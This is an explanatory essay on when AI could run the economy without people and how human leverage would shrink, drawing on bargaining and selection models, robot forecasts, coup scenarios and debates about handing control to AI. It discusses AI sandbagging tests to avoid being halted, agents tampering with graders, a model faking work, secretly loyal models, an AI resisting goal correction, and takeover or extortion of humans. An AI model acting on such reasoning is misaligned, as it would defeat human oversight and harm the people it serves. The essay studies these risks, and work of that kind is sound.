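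The test depends on what AIs have in place as well as what they know how to do. An AI that could run a power station might still fail if it had no robots there when everyone died. Cotra expects any such gap to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

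Another Planned Obsolescence essay describes three thresholds that AI could cross in any industry. Cotra uses farming as her first example. Yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because a tractor can't farm alone. AIs reach *adequacy* when an industry could still produce something without people. They reach *parity* when losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when the industry would do better without people. In Mohseni's terms, independence is just above 0 at adequacy and has reached 1 by supremacy.

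Cotra thinks AIs are very close to adequacy in AI research. She guesses that they could reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. By then they would need far less data to learn new skills, such as operating robots, mines and chip factories. The main step left in taking over chip and electricity production would be building enough machines for them to control. To be self-sufficient, they would need only adequacy in that production.

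### Ten years or fifty?

In a 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra repeated that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

They disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee thinks no current robot hand comes close to the human hand, which has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, as was the case with self-driving cars. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

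Repairs may be a more serious problem. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. Lee once wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs and thin profits were partly to blame. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and the remaining 1% took much longer than people expected.

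Lee also asks what would happen if everyone who worked in the semiconductor industry disappeared. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on the specialists' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. An AI would probably face an easier situation than the one Lee describes, since it could learn from the specialists while they were still at work.

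This assumes that automating chip factories would be profitable. Lee wasn't sure it would be, because replacing the workers would save their wages but might not make the machines run faster. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand, so anything that makes new factories easier to staff would be very valuable. Lee accepted that. The incentive to automate is weaker for the thousands of minor products that chip factories also depend on, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work of making them, without anyone designing a machine for each product.

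AI might also become self-sufficient without ordinary robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee's objections about motors and batteries wouldn't apply to these machines. He thinks a smart enough AI would probably find something like this, but that it might take decades. Counting robots can't fully settle their disagreement, because part of it is about how quickly great intelligence leads to new technology.

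### How fast could robots multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes three stages in which they expect physical production to speed up.

In the first, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them in real time and plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double what each worker produces, and that better management could then triple output. Output could double once more as people who had lost office jobs took up manual work. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which they round to about 10. This may be too high, because the best firms do well partly because they already employ the best workers, and twice as many workers would need more tools and machines.

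In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling in this stage would take about a year, based on two estimates. The first is that American manufacturers produce about $2.60 worth of goods a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they own, so they could replace all of it in about two years. Clever management and factories that never close might cut that to a year or less. The second is that a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one.

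Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots took a year, there would be about 500 times as many robots after nine doublings, which would take five and a quarter years instead of nine.

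The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples are good evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but nobody knows how to design a machine that copies itself that fast and can also build power stations.

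Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, but by a better documented method. Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other and what equipment they hold, replaces workers, the one important input that no industry can manufacture, with robots and chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand. With construction time included, it still doubles in well under two years.

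Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. Binder finds that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half. The early doublings would also take longer, since hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years to double again.

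### What the dates depend on

| | Forethought | Binder | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to come first | AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies | AI that does human thinking at a competitive cost | Robots that are cheap, durable and easy to repair |
| Price of a robot | $100,000 | $30,000 | Not given |
| Time to earn that price | 5 months, before the cost of new factories | 6 weeks | Not given |
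| Growth after that | Doubles in about a year, then faster | Doubles in about a year at the fastest | 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots |

The price of a robot accounts for nearly all of the difference between six weeks and five months, but Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change how fast the economy could grow. Most of the effort goes into the factories, materials and power stations that robots need.

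Lee's estimate is also closer to the others than it looks from the dates. Davidson and Hadshar say that companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Getting from 100,000 to 100 million takes about ten doublings, which means ten years at one doubling a year and 20 years at one every two years, the two ends of Lee's range. He mainly disagrees about when the growth can begin, because he thinks good enough robots are still a long way off. We can't settle that with either calculation of doubling times, since both start after AI has become good enough.

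How long robots last could still change the growth rate a great deal. If a robot takes a year to produce another one and wears out after a year, the number of robots never grows. If it lasts ten years, almost all of its work adds to the total. Lee worries most about robots wearing out, but Davidson and Hadshar's payback calculation subtracts nothing for this.

Binder and Lee also draw different conclusions from jobs that machines can't do. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost other jobs could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. Lee points out that such tasks are scattered, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Both could be right. An economy that had grown 20-fold would still fail Cotra's test, because it would stop if everyone died.

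### Work at a screen

AI has improved much faster at work that people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The AI succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

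In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the next-highest score listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

That is about a 16-fold rise in 13 months, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of office jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could replace a whole profession.

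The models have also been poor at judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people about older models but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to make a 3D model of a bathroom but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. An AI that had to keep a power station running without people would need to catch faked or careless work by its own copies.

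### Robots in late 2026

The evidence about physical work is less impressive. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots finished 56% of the trials. At that rate, a robot given five such jobs would finish all five without a failure about once in 18 attempts.

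Without Figure's data on human behaviour, the success rate was only 9%. This supports Cotra's view that robots need better brains more urgently than better bodies. So does the rise in the scores Anthropic lists for RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for Fable 5.2. But simulated parts don't wear out, so these scores don't address Lee's worry about repairs.

Factories are still mostly testing humanoid robots. In June, BMW was expanding its tests at plants in South Carolina and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). In August, people were still faster than the robots, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Lee expects factories to keep preferring simpler machines bolted to the floor, with a person to bring the parts and fix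 breakdowns. If so, robots could do far more of the world's work without bringing AI much closer to self-sufficiency.

### Control could come first

An AI wouldn't have to wait for robots before taking control. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers using cameras and instructions, which requires only better thinking from the AI because people do the physical work. They assume that companies would do this for profit, but an AI that had taken over could use the same methods. The Remote Labor Index may therefore be a better guide than robot trials to when such control becomes possible, although neither measures whether people would obey.

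Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AIs running, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to track how that number changes, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough of them willing, or coerce them. Hiring strangers online for errands wouldn't be enough, since some work, such as running a power station, needs people there every day. Lee thinks the number would stay in the millions or higher.

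People might work under an AI's direction for decades if Lee is right about the robots, or for only a few years if Cotra is right. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AIs could manage alone, because people would still be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace. AI Impacts argues that an AI in hiding would have trouble finding out without giving itself away. An AI that already ruled could test this by sending the workers home from one power station and seeing whether the station kept running.

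## What happens to human leverage as the need for people ends?

If a power station could run without its workers, they could no longer threaten to stop it by staying at home. Machines would probably replace people at one station after another, so human leverage would shrink gradually, and it could become too small to protect people long before it reached zero. Mohseni estimates when this would happen using a model in which humanity and AI divide the world's resources, and tests whether people end up better off than they were before AI.

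### What an indifferent AI would leave people

In the model, people get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. AI also makes people's share s times as productive, so they can match their old standard of living with a share of 1/s. If s is 4, for example, a quarter of a farm yields as much as the whole farm used to. Mohseni measures people's well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), which rises more slowly the more they already have. Before AI, when x and s were both 1, it was about 0.63.

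The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources. People need a share w of the resources to keep working, because workers need food, homes and roads. If the share they get, x, is at least w, the AI achieves κ(1 − x). If x is less than w, the AI achieves only a fraction θ of κ(1 − x), where θ is its independence.

An AI that cares nothing for people can take everything and work alone, which gets it θκ. Or it can leave people a share x and get κ(1 − x), which is better for it only if x is less than 1 − θ. So a deal that benefits both sides can leave people better off than before AI only if

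θ < 1 − max(w, 1/s)

where max(w, 1/s) is the larger of the share that keeps people working and the share that restores their old standard of living.

If s is 4 and the working share is 0.1, the limit is 0.75. An AI that could produce 60% of its full output alone would give people up to 40% of all resources to keep their help, which is more than the 25% they need to be as well off as before AI. An AI that could produce 80% alone would give them at most 20%, so they would be worse off however well they bargained.

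This also limits what comparative advantage can do for people. Noah Smith's argument implies that people would still add something to what AI can produce, which in this model means θ is below 1. But if they add 5% and need 25% to keep their old standard of living, their contribution isn't worth enough to pay for it.

Capability doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI gains in the same proportion whether it works alone or with people. An AI could become a thousand times more capable without weakening people's position, if it still needed them as much and they were still as good at bargaining. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as how capable AI is.

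The limit of 0.75 is a best case, because people may get a bad deal even when a good one is possible. An AI with all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better by refusing. In this example, a share of 0.1 gives them a well-being of 0.33, about half what they had before AI. They could end up with this little even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them.

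Mohseni also considers a hypothetical path where the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow together. A good deal is still possible on this path until the AI can produce two-thirds of its output alone, but people are already worse off than before AI when it can produce about a third alone.

### The power to do damage

People could also get better terms by threatening to harm the AI. Mohseni uses γ for the cost they could impose, measured as a share of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human help. A deal that leaves people better off than before AI is possible if the share they need is less than 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent and s is 4, γ must exceed 0.25.

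Because γ is a proportion, the same damage becomes less of a threat as the AI grows. Suppose people could destroy 30 units of an AI's output by cutting power lines. An AI that produced 100 units would rather leave people a quarter of all resources than lose 30%. One that produced 1,000 would lose only 3%, so it would accept the damage and keep the resources.

Some threats would become more powerful as the AI gained more to lose. If people could switch off every data centre, the AI would lose nearly everything, however much it produced. But it would have a strong reason to disable the switch, and it would still be better off if people didn't exist. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as a partnership, although that distinction might not matter to the people living under it.

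### How much the AI would have to care

An AI that cared about people might still treat them well even if they could not harm it or withhold anything from it. Mohseni represents this care as α, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to people's well-being. The AI's own goal gets the remaining weight, 1 − α.

Suppose a fully independent AI has all the bargaining power and is deciding whether to give people slightly more than their old standard of living. Each extra unit of resources costs it κ of its own goal, which it weights by 1 − α. People gain s/e from the unit, where e is about 2.718, and the AI weights this by α. It gives them the extra only if

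α > κ/(κ + s/e)

The table shows the care needed when s stays at 4, and when s grows as fast as the AI's capability.

| Capability (κ) | Care needed if s stays at 4 | Care needed if s is always 4κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The individual numbers mean little, because they depend on the units for the AI's goal and people's well-being. Mohseni relies only on the trend in the middle column, where the care needed approaches 1. That trend assumes the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI keeps growing relative to its value to people. An AI with a limited goal, such as running one excellent museum, might soon have all the resources it could use.

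Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters under both assumptions. About 42% of them required α to be 0.9 or more when the AI's goals were insatiable, and none did when the value of its goal didn't grow with its capability. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimism comes from assuming insatiable goals.

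An AI with modest goals could still be a problem if people wanted to be able to correct it. The museum AI might be willing to leave people rich but object to their changing its goal. Mohseni finds that the more often correction would succeed, the more the AI must care about people to tolerate it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

People have more leverage now than they will later, so they might try to make a deal that protects them afterwards. But a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain some wars, in which a declining country attacks while it still has a chance of winning.

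Suppose, using invented numbers, that people now get 60 and the AI gets 40, and that people can act together to halt AI development. If they let it continue, the two sides together will have 200. Both would be better off than now if people got 80 and the AI got 120. But once the AI no longer needs people, it could leave them 20 and keep 180, and nobody could make it hand over the other 60. People who expect this will halt development, and both sides will lose the gains they could have shared. If several companies or countries were developing AI, people might fail to act together, because each developer might carry on if it expected the others to.

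People can be more likely to halt an AI's development if it cares about them moderately than if it doesn't care at all. In one of Mohseni's examples, they halt development in 65% of possible futures when the AI cares nothing for them, although a binding promise would have made both sides better off. This rises to 86% when α, which measures how much the AI cares about people, is 0.8. People already get a good deal from a caring AI, so they have more to lose by letting it become independent. The problem disappears only when α is above about 0.995.

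A reliable way to bind the AI would also solve the problem of people losing their leverage. Mohseni thinks people should build one while they can still halt AI development, because later they would be negotiating its terms with a much stronger party. It would have to keep working even if the AI eventually outthought whoever enforced it.

People would also need to know when to stop, and the AI might not want them to know. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would gain by deliberately doing badly in tests. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and testers catch 70% of such attempts. It would hide its abilities whenever it lost less than 30 by doing so. An AI that wished people well would have the same reason to hide its abilities, so catching an AI doing this wouldn't show that it was misaligned. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't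 base the decision to halt on capability alone.

### Would an independent AI have any reason to harm people?

AI might make the world so rich that supporting people would take only a tiny share of its resources. If s were a thousand times κ, α would only have to be about 0.003, so an AI that cared very slightly about people would leave them better off than before. Mohseni accepts that growth reduces how much an AI would have to care, but points out that an AI that didn't care about people at all would still lose something by leaving them anything. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs. So the disagreement is partly about whether people's needs will shrink as fast as AI finds new uses for resources.

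Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to prefer lawful ways of getting what they want, thinks an AI that didn't need people might leave them alone. In the discussion below his 2024 post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that as people became less important, harming them would become easier for AIs but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers hardly ever stand in the way of what the rest of us want, so we have no reason to fight them, though we might have one if they ran the world's major governments.

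Hunter-gatherers may be a less reassuring example than Barnett intends, since they have lost much of their land to farmers and ranchers. Barnett considers a similar objection, that people kill wild animals by clearing forests without bearing them ill will, but he doubts that AIs would treat people this way. Mohseni agrees that people would keep their old standard of living if AIs could get everything they wanted without taking anything people have. But AIs could make people poorer without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

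A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that AIs that cared nothing for people could use extortion. They could agree among themselves to take what people owned, then offer them a settlement to avoid a fight. The offers would get worse as people had less to bargain with, and the last one might be a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett replied that even extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He hoped for something like a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view. Mohseni's model shows a gap in it, because greater wealth makes a comfortable retirement possible but bargaining guarantees people only what they would have without a deal.

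Law could provide that guarantee if it still bound AIs that did not need people. The economist Robin Hanson argues that accepting the same law matters more than sharing the same values, and that under a shared law people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

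AIs might want to enforce property law to protect their property from each other. They might then hesitate to rob people, in case that weakened everyone's property rights. This is a reasonable hope, but many societies have protected some groups' property while taking that of others.

Some very unequal partnerships do last in nature. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria and have lasted because the cells still need them. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential part of their work. Farm animals have lasted because people control their breeding, but Mohseni doubts that anyone hoping for a partnership with AI has that arrangement in mind.

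### Rewarding AIs that help

People decide every day which AI models to fund, copy and repair, so they don't have to bargain with AI as a single party. Their choices could favour helpful models even if no AI ever chose to cooperate. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this as natural selection among families of AIs that share a design. Each copy either spends some of its resources helping people or spends them all making more copies.

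Families of AI copies that never help people grow a little faster in normal times than families that sometimes help. But copies of one model can all fail together, such as from a shared flaw or a power shortage, and they may then need people to restore them. If people restore only the helpful copies, a family that never helps dies out at the first such failure, while one that sometimes helps survives.

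Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and helping costs a copy 10% of its growth. If people always restore helpful copies and never restore selfish ones, and the AIs can't restore themselves, natural selection favours helping 20% of the time, which is the chance of failure divided by the cost of helping. Each of the conditions matters a great deal:

- If people make mistakes, they must restore at least about 86% of the helpful copies and no more than 14% of the selfish ones. Otherwise, selection favours no help at all.
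- If the AIs can restore themselves even about a fifth as well as people can, selection also favours no help.

Human leverage ends much earlier in Lo and Zhao's model than in the bargaining example, where the limit is 0.75. One number concerns repairs and the other everything the AI produces, so they measure different things. But an AI in Lo and Zhao's model could lose its reason to help people while it still needed them for most of its work.

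People could strengthen the incentive by rewarding helpful AIs in normal times too. If the reward made up for what an AI lost by helping, selection would favour AIs that always helped. But somebody has to find out which AIs are helpful, and because this takes effort and benefits everyone, each person would rather leave it to others. As the number of AIs grew, each would also get a smaller share of the limited help people can give.

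Even if AIs continue to help people somewhat, it may not be enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, selfish AIs harm people, and the harm grows with the number of AIs per person. If the AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves the AIs vulnerable too, and people never die out. If the AIs can grow on their own, people may disappear.

Punishing selfish AIs has a similar difficulty. Penalties that are too weak change nothing, while very strong ones can give an AI more to gain from looking helpful or avoiding detection than from helping. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them. The evaluation supports one part of the model, but nobody has yet observed the long-run selection the model describes.

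Mohseni also considers selection and calculates how effective the punishment has to be. Suppose aligned AIs leave 25% of their resources to people, while misaligned AIs leave nothing and so grow faster. If monitors take half the resources of every misaligned AI they catch, they have to catch more than half of the misaligned AIs to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned AIs spread. With monitors that would catch 90% if all were trustworthy, misaligned AIs die out if they start below 44% of the population and take over if they start above it.

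### Governments and companies that no longer need people

Human leverage could also disappear without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. People have some direct control through their votes and purchases. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers also has reasons of its own to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, and a company that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept.

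These reasons would weaken as AI took over the work. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Countries with a lot of oil provide some evidence for this. As Mohseni notes, states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. This isn't inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy with a great deal of oil money, though it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil.

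Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because power in one area affects the others. For example, voters could ask their government to protect jobs. But the companies that gained most from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and changing public opinion, and if they succeeded they would become richer still. A company or country that kept people in their jobs would also risk losing to competitors that didn't.

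Retired people still have influence, which is a good reason to doubt that people who don't work must lose theirs. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensions and healthcare for retired people, though nobody needs their labour. Retired people vote, and many younger voters love them or expect to be old themselves one day. But other people in these countries still pay most of the taxes and staff the army. We don't know how long voting would protect people if nearly everyone were retired.

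### Coups without supporters

A ruler could use AI to escape dependence on people much faster. La Boétie's tyrant depended on his subjects' eyes and hands. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to him. He wouldn't have to win over the army first, and after the coup he could replace even his closest allies.

Such a leader might not need to plan the coup. Forethought imagines a country that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because it fears a rival. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides what they should do if the two conflict. Some years later, the head of state gives an illegal order of a kind that human soldiers have sometimes refused, and the robots carry it out.

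The head of an AI company staffed mostly by AIs could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could make its successors loyal to him too, until one of them was running military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they get a chance to act on them. A coup might not require control of the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in some past coups.

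A small group could also keep the most capable AIs to itself and use them to design weapons or hack the army's robots. It would then not need human weapons designers, who might tell someone about the project.

All this requires AI far more capable than today's, and governments and armies willing to rely on it. Forethought suggests ways to prevent a coup while people still staff those institutions. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and bar any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. Developers could train AIs to obey the law and let independent groups check them for hidden loyalties. These measures are meant to limit a ruler's control over AI, much as divided loyalties have always limited control over human helpers. A determined leader might abolish many of them, but doing so would give people some warning while they could still resist.

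A power-seeking AI could benefit from a human coup. Forethought points out that the plotters might unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI, which would help them seize power and later take it from them. By then the plotters would have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have stopped the AI.

### Giving up control willingly

Some people who build AI expect humanity to hand over control voluntarily. Mills (25 November 2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a number of employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought people would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The argument resembles one about self-driving cars: if they are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, if an AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone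 else, refusing to let it decide might be irrational or even wrong.

Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

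Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. But he didn't address his earlier remarks, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

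The distinction is clear for a single task but less so for thousands. A government could keep the right to decide everything while AIs wrote its software, forecast its budget and ran its hospitals. If officials no longer understood this work, they could still approve or reject the AIs' proposals but would have little basis for choosing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

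It therefore matters whether people can take a decision back. A hospital that let an AI choose drug doses could keep enough trained pharmacists to choose them without the AI. That would cost money every year and might seem wasteful if the AI hardly ever made a mistake. People would be paying to keep their leverage, and a competing hospital could save money by giving it up.

Some people seem to have already decided that a handover will happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this view a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a Harvard lecture that people share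 it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

If people believe that everyone else will hand over control to AI, their belief could help bring this about, because each person has little reason to refuse alone, even if nearly everyone would prefer to keep control. A misaligned AI could then gain control without hiring, threatening or dividing anyone, as long as it seemed trustworthy until people had handed control over.
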